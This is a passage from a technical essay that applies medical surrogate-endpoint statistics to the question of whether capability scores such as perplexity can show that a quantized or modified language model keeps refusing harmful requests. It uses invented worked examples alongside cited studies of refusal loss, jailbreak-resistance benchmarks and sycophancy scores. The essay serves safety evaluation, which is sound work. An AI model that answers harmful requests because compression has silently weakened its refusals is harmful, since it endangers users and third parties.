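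Freedman and colleagues concluded that β should be at least four times its standard error. At that ratio, a surrogate that actually explains the whole treatment effect has about a 92 percent chance of being shown to explain at least half of it, compared with 39 percent when β is only twice its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs replied that investigators who had measured the effect on the true endpoint that precisely would no longer need a surrogate.

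Both of those intervals extend above 1, and the one from the interferon trial also extends below 0, because the proportion explained is not a true proportion. Copy D writes better than the original, and that alone would have raised its refusal rate by 5 points, but its refusal rate fell by 15 points at each level of quality. Its total loss is 10 points, so the formula gives 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Another copy could lose 10 points through worse writing and gain 5 at each level of quality. Its total effect would be −5 and its adjusted effect +5, so the formula would give 1 − 5/(−5) = 2.

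Testers of language models can get precise estimates because they can easily run many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, copy B's loss of 25 points is already about 12 standard errors. But the ratio still requires dividing by β, which a developer who quantizes a model hopes is close to zero. The closer β is to zero, the less meaningful the ratio becomes.

Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting two numbers in its place, and statisticians later extended both to data from many trials. The adjusted association is the link between S and T within each treatment group. The relative effect is the effect on T divided by the effect on S. In the interferon trial it was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. For copy C the relative effect is undefined, because it would be 15 divided by zero.

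### Principal surrogacy and causal necessity

A less obvious flaw in adjusting for the surrogate is that it compares different prompts. Copy A replied well to 600 prompts and the original to 800, so the refusal rates among well-written replies come from different sets. Similarly, in a drug trial, patients whose blood pressure is low on the drug may differ from those whose blood pressure is low on placebo. Randomisation balances the two groups at the start, but not the subgroups defined later by the surrogate.

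Weir and Taylor summarise a definition that avoids this, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. It uses potential outcomes, the results each patient would have under each treatment. S(0) and S(1) are a patient's surrogate values under the control and the new treatment, and T(0) and T(1) are the corresponding true endpoints. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by the pair S(0) and S(1), then compare T(0) with T(1) within each group. Because the treatment cannot change a patient's pair, each comparison is of the same people under the two treatments.

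S is a principal surrogate if T(0) and T(1) have the same distribution in every group where S(0) = S(1). The underlying requirement, which Frangakis and Rubin call causal necessity, is that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it also affects the surrogate.

For copy A, the invented prompts might divide like this:

| Which model replied well | Prompts | Original refuses | Copy A refuses |
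|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Only the original | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Neither | 200 | 80 | 80 |

Causal necessity holds because refusal changed only where quality did. If the original had instead refused 560 of the prompts in the top row and 160 of those in the middle row, the totals would be the same, so copy A would still satisfy Prentice's conditions. But among the prompts to which both models replied well, copy A would refuse 20 fewer than the original, so causal necessity would fail. For copy C, suppose that both models reply well to the same 800 prompts. Causal necessity then fails, because refusals fell from 800 to 650 although quality did not change on any prompt.

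Causal necessity alone doesn't make a surrogate useful. A treatment should also affect the outcome where it affects the surrogate. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes a good surrogate as one for which the treatment has little or no effect on the outcome in groups whose surrogate is unchanged, and some effect in groups whose surrogate changes. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, proposed a surface that shows how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. For copy A, refusal falls by 50 points where good writing was lost and doesn't fall elsewhere.

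In medicine, investigators see only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, so they cannot tell which group a patient belongs to without further assumptions. With language models, a tester can run both models on the same prompt and observe S and T for each. If the replies vary from run to run, the tester can repeat each prompt and compare rates. Principal surrogacy is therefore easier to check for language models than for drugs, as long as the tester can measure S and T on the same prompt.

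### The surrogate paradox

Copy D writes better than the original, and well-written replies are more often refusals, yet copy D refuses less. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a good effect on the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The anti-arrhythmic drugs in CAST are the best-known case.

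A little algebra shows how it arises. Suppose that refusal rises with quality along a straight line in each model. The original's refusal rate is a₀ + b₀m₀, where m₀ is its average quality, b₀ is the slope and a₀ is the refusal rate at zero quality. The copy's refusal rate is a₁ + b₁m₁. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives:

effect on T = b₀(m₁ − m₀) + [(a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)m₁]

The first term is the effect you would predict from the surrogate using the original's line. The bracket is the difference between the two lines at the copy's average quality. The paradox occurs when the first term is positive and the bracket is negative and larger in magnitude. For copy D, the first term is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the bracket is −15, so the sum is −10. For copy C, the first term is zero, so the whole loss comes from the bracket.

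A correlation between S and T, however strong, gives no information about the bracket. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show this with a graph of two straight lines, one for each treatment group, with every patient exactly on their group's line. The correlation within each group is perfect, but because the lines have different slopes, the surrogate can fall while the outcome rises. They add that in a similar graph the outcome could rise or fall with no change in the surrogate.

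Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1 on each prompt, and the probability of refusal equals the quality score in the original model and 0.8 times the score in the copy. If average quality rises from 0.80 in the original to 0.90 in the copy, the average refusal rate falls from 80 to 72 percent. Yet within either model alone, quality predicts the probability of refusal exactly.

The slopes can differ when the surrogate combines things that matter with things that don't. Baker and Kramer cite a trial in which fewer men developed prostate cancer on finasteride than on placebo, but a larger share of the cancers in the finasteride group was high-grade. If only high-grade cancers kill, the drug could reduce the total number of cancers while increasing deaths. According to Baker and Kramer, the surrogate leads to the right conclusion if the two lines coincide (Prentice's conditional independence)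 or if investigators can predict both lines accurately from earlier studies, which they rarely can.

The statistician Tyler VanderWeele described three routes to the paradox, which MacCormick and colleagues present as questions to ask of any surrogate. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, without acting through the surrogate. Rounding a model's weights could do this if it damaged refusal separately from writing. The second is whether something else might cause both the surrogate and the good outcome. For example, prompts on familiar topics could produce both better prose and more refusals. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different cases from those where the surrogate affects the outcome. A rounded copy could write better only on prompts where writing has no bearing on refusal.

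Principal surrogacy does not rule out the paradox, because causal necessity does not restrict what happens to the outcome where the surrogate changes. A copy might replace 100 clumsy refusals with 100 fluent, harmful answers and leave every other reply alone. Quality would rise, refusal would fall, and causal necessity would hold. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, warn that the paradox can occur whichever method investigators use to validate a surrogate. Statisticians have found conditions that exclude it, but these are sufficient, not necessary, so a surrogate that fails one may still be sound. Hsiao and Parast also note that checking such conditions in a completed study is of little use, because investigators already know the effect on the outcome in that study. They need to know whether the paradox will occur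 in the next study.

### What a quality gate assumes

The inference "perplexity has not changed, so refusal has not changed" has the same steps as the derivation from conditional independence. It needs two premises: that the modification had no effect on the surrogate, perplexity, and that perplexity captures every effect of the modification on refusal. In the potential-outcomes framework, the second premise is called causal necessity. The gate doesn't need perplexity to have prognostic value, which only matters when someone infers an effect on refusal from a change in perplexity.

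That advantage is smaller than it may seem. If perplexity were unrelated to refusal, conditional independence could hold only for modifications that leave refusal unchanged, so the developer would need to know already whether a modification changed refusal before knowing that conditional independence held.

The premise of no effect on the surrogate also requires the whole distribution of S to stay the same, but a gate usually checks only an average. An artificial dataset, slightly altered from one by Buyse and Molenberghs, has two groups of 500 patients and a surrogate with grades 0, 1 and 2. In the control group, 50, 300 and 150 patients have these grades, and in the treatment group 150, 100 and 250 do, so the average grade is 1.2 in both. If 20, 70 and 80 percent of patients at the three grades have a good outcome whichever treatment they get, conditional independence holds, but the overall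 rate of good outcomes is 68 percent in the control group and 60 percent in the treatment group. Perplexity can likewise stay unchanged when gains and losses offset each other.

Causal necessity allows no exceptions, so one confirmed counterexample refutes it for the modification concerned. Kadadekar reports one in a version of Llama 3.2 3B whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used quantization method. The model's average BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply matches a reference answer in meaning, changed by 0.00 points, but its refusal rate fell by 20.91 points. To check the labels, Kadadekar had a second, stronger judge model relabel 11,470 replies from across the study. All ten of the study's hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger classifications stayed the same.

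The true change in BERTScore may have been slightly different from zero. Causal necessity would then hold in a technical sense, but a metric that barely moves while a fifth of refusals disappear would still be useless for a gate. The counterexample covers only one copy and one metric, so it does not show that BERTScore fails for 8-bit storage or that perplexity would have missed this loss. It also does not rule out a metric that usually predicts changes in refusal but is sometimes wrong. Developers might accept such a metric if they knew how often it failed.

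### No shared unit of measurement

Confirming the criteria takes much more detailed data than refuting them. Kadadekar's counterexample uses one quality score and one refusal rate for the whole model, before and after quantization. Conditional independence, the proportion explained and the sorting of prompts into groups all require S and T for each prompt. The invented example has both because the judges label quality and refusal on the same reply.

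Real tests seldom measure capability and safety on the same prompts. Developers usually compute perplexity on encyclopedia text rather than on the harmful requests, so nobody can compare refusal rates at equal perplexity. Kadadekar also measured quality and safety with separate sets of tests. For the same reason, Schultzberg concludes that Prentice's condition "cannot be naturally assessed" in offline tests of AI products.

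A tester could create a shared unit by computing perplexity on the harmful requests, but any success would validate that new measurement, not the encyclopedia-text score that the gate uses. Scoring the quality of replies to those requests with a metric such as BERTScore requires a reference answer. If the reference is a refusal, the metric is already partly a refusal test. If it is a helpful answer, a model loses points for refusing well.

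Even a perfect result on shared prompts would not answer the developer's main question, because Schultzberg proves that surrogacy within each trial and prediction across trials are logically independent. In one construction, Prentice's conditions hold exactly within every modification, but a higher score goes with a better outcome in half of the modifications and a worse one in the other half, so the effect on the score can't be used to predict whether the next modification will help or harm. In another, the effects on the score and the outcome are equal in every modification, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. Prentice's conditions still fail every time because the score is a noisy measurement for each individual.

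In medical statistics, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, treat it as established that a single trial is not enough to validate a surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, urge investigators who rely on a surrogate to consider recording the true endpoint too, even when their trial is too small to support conclusions about it, because later validation needs both. A developer could do the same by running a short refusal test on every modified copy of a model and recording the result with the capability scores.

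## Criteria that need many trials

A developer who runs a short refusal test on every modified copy of a model soon has a pair of effects for each copy, one on the capability score and one on refusal. Medical statisticians use similar pairs, one per trial, in the method that *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) calls the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

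One trial gives only one pair of effects. To predict the next drug's effect on the outcome, investigators can only multiply its effect on the surrogate by the relative effect from that trial. This amounts to drawing a straight line through the origin and a single point on a graph of one effect against the other. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) calls this a strong assumption. Investigators also can't tell from a single point how far other trials scatter around the line, so they cannot calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the next trial's effect will probably fall. A line through the origin also assumes that no change in the surrogate means no change in the outcome, but a developer using a quality gate needs to find out whether that is true.

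### Two stages

Buyse and colleagues start with data on every patient in several trials. In the first stage they estimate two effects in each trial. For patient i in trial j:

Sᵢⱼ = μⱼ + αⱼZᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = νⱼ + βⱼZᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ and νⱼ are the control group's averages, αⱼ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and βⱼ is its effect on the true endpoint. The errors eᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are how far a patient is from their group's average.

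In the second stage each trial becomes one point, and the statistician fits a line through the points:

βⱼ = intercept + slope × αⱼ + scatter

Investigators predict the outcome of a new trial that measured only the surrogate by putting the trial's effect on the surrogate into this equation. A fuller version also uses the control group's average, μⱼ, as a predictor.

Even if a drug has no effect on the surrogate on average, variation in its effect on the surrogate across trials can still predict its effect on the outcome. The method therefore avoids Prentice's requirement that the treatment affect both endpoints, but it needs many trials. Buyse and colleagues also tried estimating both stages at once. In simulations with 10 trials that differed little from one another, their software reached a solution in 44 percent of runs. With 50 trials, it did so in 98 percent.

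### Individual-level and trial-level R-squared

The two stages give two measures of surrogate quality, both between 0 and 1. Individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between the errors e and u. It is high if patients who do better on the surrogate than others in their group also do better on the outcome. Trial-level R-squared is the squared correlation between the effects αⱼ and βⱼ. It is high if treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

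Individual-level R-squared uses only differences within groups, and trial-level R-squared uses only differences between them, so either can be high while the other is low. Suppose that in every version of a model, a prompt whose reply scores one point above that version's average for quality also scores one point above its average for refusal. Individual-level R-squared is then 1. But if four modifications change average quality by −2, −2, +2 and +2 points and average refusal by −2, +2, −2 and +2, trial-level R-squared is 0. The values are reversed if each modification changes average refusal by the same amount as average quality, while quality and refusal scores are uncorrelated across prompts within each version.

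Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials with 1,194 patients, which compared two drug combinations for advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was time until the cancer progressed and the outcome was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale. Four trials were too few, so they treated the hospitals in the two larger trials as separate units, which gave 50 units in all. Trial-level R-squared was 0.94 and individual-level R-squared was 0.89, and they concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival.

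They also used the hospitals to predict the results of the two smaller trials. In one, with 274 patients, they predicted an effect on survival of 0.17, and the actual effect was 0.14. In the other, with 125 patients, they predicted 0.10, and the actual effect was 0.03. These are good predictions, but their standard errors, 0.13 and 0.20, were too large to distinguish a benefit from no effect.

The 0.94 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. All 50 units compared the same two treatments, so it cannot show whether the relationship would hold for a third drug. Some units had as few as two patients. In units that small, chance shifts both estimates in the same direction, because patients whose cancer happens to progress late also tend to die late.

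The surrogate was weaker in the interferon trial for macular degeneration, where change in vision at six months stood in for change at one year. A single-trial analysis was inconclusive because the drug had no statistically significant effect on either measure. Buyse and colleagues instead treated the trial's 36 centres as units and found a trial-level R-squared of 0.69 and an individual-level R-squared of 0.48. They judged both too low for a reliable surrogate.

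Buyse and colleagues call a surrogate valid only if individual-level and trial-level R-squared are both close to 1. Perplexity on encyclopedia text could never meet that standard as a surrogate for refusal, because individual-level R-squared requires both measurements on the same prompt. But the measure relevant to the developer's decision is trial-level R-squared, which needs only the effects on perplexity and refusal for each copy. NICE, in guidance that Weir and Taylor reproduce, likewise treats association among patients as insufficient on its own and asks for a meta-analysis of effects across trials.

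### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer cannot tell from R-squared how large a change in the surrogate has to be to be meaningful. In *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) review two related objections by the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues. First, perfect prediction requires an R-squared of 1, which never happens in practice, and nobody knows what lower value is enough. Second, when R-squared is below 1, some uncertainty about the new trial's outcome remains however many patients it enrols, whereas investigators who measure the outcome directly can reduce their uncertainty as far as they like by enrolling more.

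Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure in the surrogate's own units. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole prediction interval for the effect on the outcome lies on one side of zero. In medicine, this is usually the smallest improvement that predicts a benefit. Compression tends to make models worse, so in the example below it is the smallest drop in benchmark score that predicts a drop in refusals.

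| Copy (invented figures) | Change in benchmark average (points) | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −10 |
| 3 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | −3 | −13 |
| 5 | −4 | −16 |
| 6 | −5 | −14 |
| 7 | −6 | −23 |
| 8 | −7 | −21 |

The best-fitting line is:

predicted change in refusal = −2 + 3 × change in benchmark average

Trial-level R-squared is 0.83, so the benchmark accounts for most of the variation in refusal among these copies. The 95 percent prediction interval for a new copy whose benchmark average changes by α₀ is the prediction plus or minus

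t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (α₀ − ᾱ)² / Σ(αⱼ − ᾱ)²)

where n is the number of copies (8), s is the typical distance of a copy from the line (3.65 points), t is a multiplier for small samples (2.45), ᾱ is the average benchmark change (−3.5), and the sum in the denominator is 42. The calculation treats each effect as exactly measured. Real tests are noisy, and Schultzberg corrects for this when applying the method to AI products.

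| Benchmark change of a new copy | Predicted change in refusal | 95 percent prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −12.6 to +8.6 |
| −2 | −8 | −17.7 to +1.7 |
| −3 | −11 | −20.5 to −1.5 |
| −5 | −17 | −26.7 to −7.3 |

The upper end of the interval reaches zero at a benchmark loss of about 2.5 points. This loss is called the surrogate threshold effect. If a new copy loses more than that, the developer can be fairly confident that it also refuses less often. If it loses less, the developer can't tell from the benchmark whether refusal has gone up or down.

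### When the surrogate does not change

A quality gate approves copies at the top of that table. When the benchmark score doesn't change, the predicted change in refusal is the intercept, −2 points. The interval around that prediction runs from −12.6 to +8.6, so it includes losses of more than 10 points. A copy with an unchanged benchmark score could therefore be a hidden-danger case, even though the benchmark predicts refusal well across the eight copies.

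Testing hundreds more copies would narrow the interval at zero only to about −9 to +5, if they followed the same line with the same scatter. The remaining width comes from real variation among copies with the same benchmark score.

A higher R-squared does not necessarily help either. If the eight benchmark changes ran from 0 to −14 instead of 0 to −7, with the same line and each copy just as far from it, R-squared would rise from 0.83 to 0.95 because the copies would differ more from one another. The interval at zero would still be −12.6 to +8.6. Among the four copies with the smallest benchmark losses, which are most like those that pass a gate, R-squared is only 0.55. A developer could therefore make a metric look better by adding badly damaged copies to the study, without learning anything about the copies that pass.

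Weir and Taylor describe an earlier model by the statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes that separates these quantities. In that model, a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria has an intercept of zero and a nonzero slope, and a perfect surrogate also has no scatter. A gate depends on the intercept and the scatter. The slope, which people usually have in mind when they say that two measurements go together, makes no difference when the effect on the surrogate is zero.

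The surrogate threshold effect also does not solve the gate's problem, because the gate has to rule out a change and the threshold only shows when a surrogate can confirm one. To rule out a loss, the lower end of the interval has to stay above the chosen margin. With a margin of 5 points, a new copy in this example would have to score about 3.5 points *better* than the original on the benchmark, which is outside the range of the data.

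### The cut-offs agencies use

Few agencies say how strong the relationship must be. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 73 bodies that assess health technologies, of which 29 had guidance on surrogates. Only Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which evaluates treatments for the country's health system, discussed numerical cut-offs. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) sets them for the correlation between effects across trials, which is the square root of trial-level R-squared:

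| Correlation | R-squared | Status of the surrogate | What an effect on the surrogate can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | Valid | An effect on the outcome |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.72 | Unclear | An effect on the outcome, if it exceeds the surrogate threshold effect |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | Not valid | Nothing about the outcome |

A correlation reaches the top class only if the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval is at least 0.85. The eight invented copies have a correlation of 0.91, but with so few copies the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.98, so the benchmark would not qualify. Weir and Taylor apply the lower cut-off to the lower end of the interval as well, which would make the benchmark invalid. In the middle class, IQWiG accepts proof of an effect on the outcome if the whole 95 percent interval for the new effect on the surrogate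 lies beyond the threshold, and a weaker "indication" if only the 80 percent interval does.

These classes apply in full only when the validation study is reliable. IQWiG reviewed 15 publications on colon cancer and 6 on breast cancer and rated their reliability as low overall. It did not accept even disease-free survival in early colon cancer as a proven surrogate, although two studies had found a high correlation.

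Drug companies consider the rules too strict. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (2025), Buch and Schönstein, who work for Boehringer Ingelheim, simulated trials in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and a treatment that cut the rate of both events by 30 percent, the threshold method validated the surrogate only about 40 percent of the time, and the correlation method validated it less often. Practice elsewhere is much looser. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 FDA cancer approvals that relied on surrogates. The surrogate had no documented correlation with survival in 61 percent of them, and a correlation consistently at or above 0.85 in only 5 percent.

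The main objection to any fixed threshold is that the right number depends on the context. Weir and Taylor raise it against IQWiG's classes, and IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. According to a review hosted by NICE, FDA guidance from 2018 sets no quantitative criteria for how strongly a biomarker must relate to the clinical outcome. The invented copies support the objection, since the same scatter at zero can occur with an R-squared of 0.83 or 0.95. An Australian working group asks companies to report the intercept and slope with their confidence intervals, along with R-squared and the surrogate threshold effect, and this approach suits a gate better.

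IQWiG's cut-offs also serve a different purpose from the gate's. If a treatment has no significant effect on a surrogate, even a valid one, IQWiG concludes that an effect on the outcome is unproven, not that there is none. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) requires a well-founded definition of which differences are too small to matter before a treatment can be judged to do no harm. For a modified model, that definition would be a margin for how many refusals it can lose.

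### Whether the next trial resembles the old ones

All these predictions assume that the new trial belongs with the old ones. Buyse and colleagues call this a "leap of faith" when the treatment is new. Stijven and Gilbert formally assume that the observed trials are independent draws from one population of possible trials, and that the new trial comes from the same population. In their study of antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, the population is every late-stage vaccine trial that someone could have run in 2020 and 2021. They admit this notion is "arguably vague" and say the results do not extend to vaccines that work in a very different way. A developer would similarly have to say which modifications the eight copies represent. If all eight are quantized, they provide no information about a fine-tuned copy.

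Investigators can check part of this by leaving out one trial at a time and predicting it from the rest. When copy 2 is left out, the predicted refusal change from the other seven invented copies is −3.1 for a one-point benchmark loss, with an interval from about −12 to +6. The actual change was −10, which is within the interval, but a developer who relied on the central prediction would have badly underestimated the drop. This check only tests whether the old copies resemble one another. The new copy's refusal rate is deliberately left unmeasured, so no analysis of past data can show that it follows the same line.

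Recent work mostly tries to measure the risk this creates. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes ways to estimate how well a study's conclusion would withstand the surrogate paradox when the study relies solely on a surrogate validated in an earlier one. Hsiao and Parast point out that earlier methods assume linear relationships and normally distributed effects, and propose a more flexible approach. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a surrogate's performance can change merely because the new study enrols a different mix of patients, and argues for caution rather than convenient, untestable assumptions.

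Another approach is to make the assumption narrower. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) assume that people with the same background characteristics and surrogate values have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. This lets them adjust for a different mix of people without assuming that average effects carry over, which in general they do not. The narrower condition is still an assumption, and they also need a version of Prentice's conditional independence. In *Methods for evaluation of surrogate endpoints for health technology assessment*, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and Heeg suggest borrowing information from other classes of treatment when data are scarce, which helps only if those classes behave somewhat alike. The direct check is to keep measuring the outcome in at least some new trials.

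### Causal effects and causal association

In 2009 the statisticians Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene sorted the methods for evaluating surrogates into two groups. Causal-effects methods, which include Prentice's criteria, combine the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and lowering it by that much prevents a known share of strokes, then the drug should prevent that share. Causal-association methods, which include the meta-analytic method and principal surrogacy, compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome, without requiring that the surrogate cause the outcome.

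According to Weir and Taylor, vaccine researchers have mostly adopted causal-effects methods, and cancer researchers causal-association methods. Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013) reviewed 88 papers in *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* and concluded that methods with a causal basis, among which they count principal surrogacy, are preferable in theory. They found meta-analytic and related methods ahead in practice, mainly because these are easier to compute and interpret. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) still divides the field in much the same way, between methods that measure association and methods that estimate how much of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate.

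The causal-effects approach does not seem to work for perplexity and refusal. A model does not refuse a request because it predicts encyclopedia text well. Both depend on the model's weights, and a modification can change one without the other. The association approach could still work, because a metric can be a useful warning sign without causing the outcome, as long as the same kind of damage reliably affects both.

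The association school still needs knowledge of causes. Buyse and colleagues write that the decision to apply a relationship found for earlier treatments to a new one rests mainly on biology, with statistics in support. A developer who wants to pool 4-bit copies with 8-bit ones, or copies made by different quantization methods, likewise needs some reason to think that quantization damages refusal in the same way in each.

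## The case for relying on retained capability

The simplest reason to expect a modified model to keep refusing harmful requests if it keeps its capabilities is that both depend on the same predictions. The model writes a refusal the same way it writes a proof or a recipe, by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, so a modification that barely changes those probabilities should barely change its behaviour. Developers who rely on retained capability can also argue that the usual capability metrics are precise and take little compute, and that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability from one model to another.

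### Small changes in predictions

Information theory turns the first argument into a guarantee. If p is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token and q is the probability that the copy gives to it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions is

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero only if the two models agree completely. The divergences of successive tokens add up over a reply, provided the tester averages them over replies written by the original. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the probability of any outcome, including a refusal, can move:

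change in probability of refusal ≤ √(total D / 2)

Suppose a judge model can recognise a refusal from its first 20 tokens. If D averages 0.0001 per token, the total over those tokens is 0.002, and the refusal rate can't change by more than about 3 percentage points. If D averages 0.01, the limit is 32 points. These are worst cases, and the real change may be much smaller. The guarantee holds however refusal works inside the model. It is also consistent with results from mild compression, where 8-bit copies have often refused about as many harmful requests as their originals.

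But the developer has to measure D on harmful requests. Perplexity doesn't measure D, because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. Computing D on encyclopedia text comes closer, but such text contains few or no harmful requests. Even if one token in 10,000 came from a reply to a harmful request, D could be as high as 1 on those tokens and add only 0.0001 to the average.

The guarantee also assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Many safety tests instead have the model always pick the most likely token, to make results easier to repeat. In those tests, if "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied as the first word of a reply, a tiny shift in their probabilities can turn a refusal into compliance.

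### Safety scores that rise with capability

The evidence that safety scores rise with capability comes mainly from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study meant to criticize safety benchmarks. It examined how many of these benchmarks measure something other than general ability, using 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral that are now long out of date.

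They first scored the models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as the model's capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

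For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation with the capability score, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. They reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They counted any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
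|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks refined by another model | −42.8% |
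| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely followed capability. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

The high correlations are for the wrong benchmarks to reassure a developer at a quality gate. The jailbreak tests are the closest to a refusal test, because they send the model harmful requests that use tricks meant to get past its refusals. All three correlate negatively with capability. With only 26 models, chance often produces correlations of up to about 39 percent in either direction, so these results fit either no relationship or a mild negative one. They don't support the idea that more capable models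 refuse more reliably.

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may follow capability, while scores on tests of a model's tendencies may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. ETHICS tests moral knowledge, whereas refusal is a tendency. A copy of a model that has kept its general ability will probably keep its ETHICS score, so the developer can expect it to recognise wrongdoing, although it might still help with that wrongdoing.

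### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A larger and more recent study looked at whether safety benchmarks measure one thing or several. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from 192 models to the prompts of eight benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the test-takers are models, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer:

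P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gives a safe reply half the time. If a is 2 and the model's ability is one unit higher, it does so 88 percent of the time.

This gave each model a separate ability estimate for each benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, to see how few underlying factors could account for the differences between them. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent, and three, the number they chose, explained 77 percent.

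| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

In the 2026 study, refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. This makes it hard for one capability score to stand in for safety as a whole. If a score correlates at 0.8 with one of two uncorrelated quantities, it can correlate at no more than 0.6 with the other, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1. TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with capability in the 2024 study, which limits how closely refusal strictness could also correlate with capability. The 2026 study's main results compare safety benchmarks only with one another, so they don't show how close that correlation is.

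Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations ranged from −0.67 to −0.77). A modification that makes a model less strict could therefore raise its helpfulness score while lowering its refusal rate. The research institute Ai2 used its analysis tool BenchMIRT to find a related split within the WildJailbreak benchmark, where harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and harmless ones with general reasoning. Retained capability may therefore be a better guide to over-refusal than to refusal.

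The evidence that there is more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. One version of the researchers' statistical test favoured two factors, and they say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also warns that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which the method was designed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more prompts than models, the reverse of most human testing, and had to constrain their estimates to keep them stable.

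### Cost and precision

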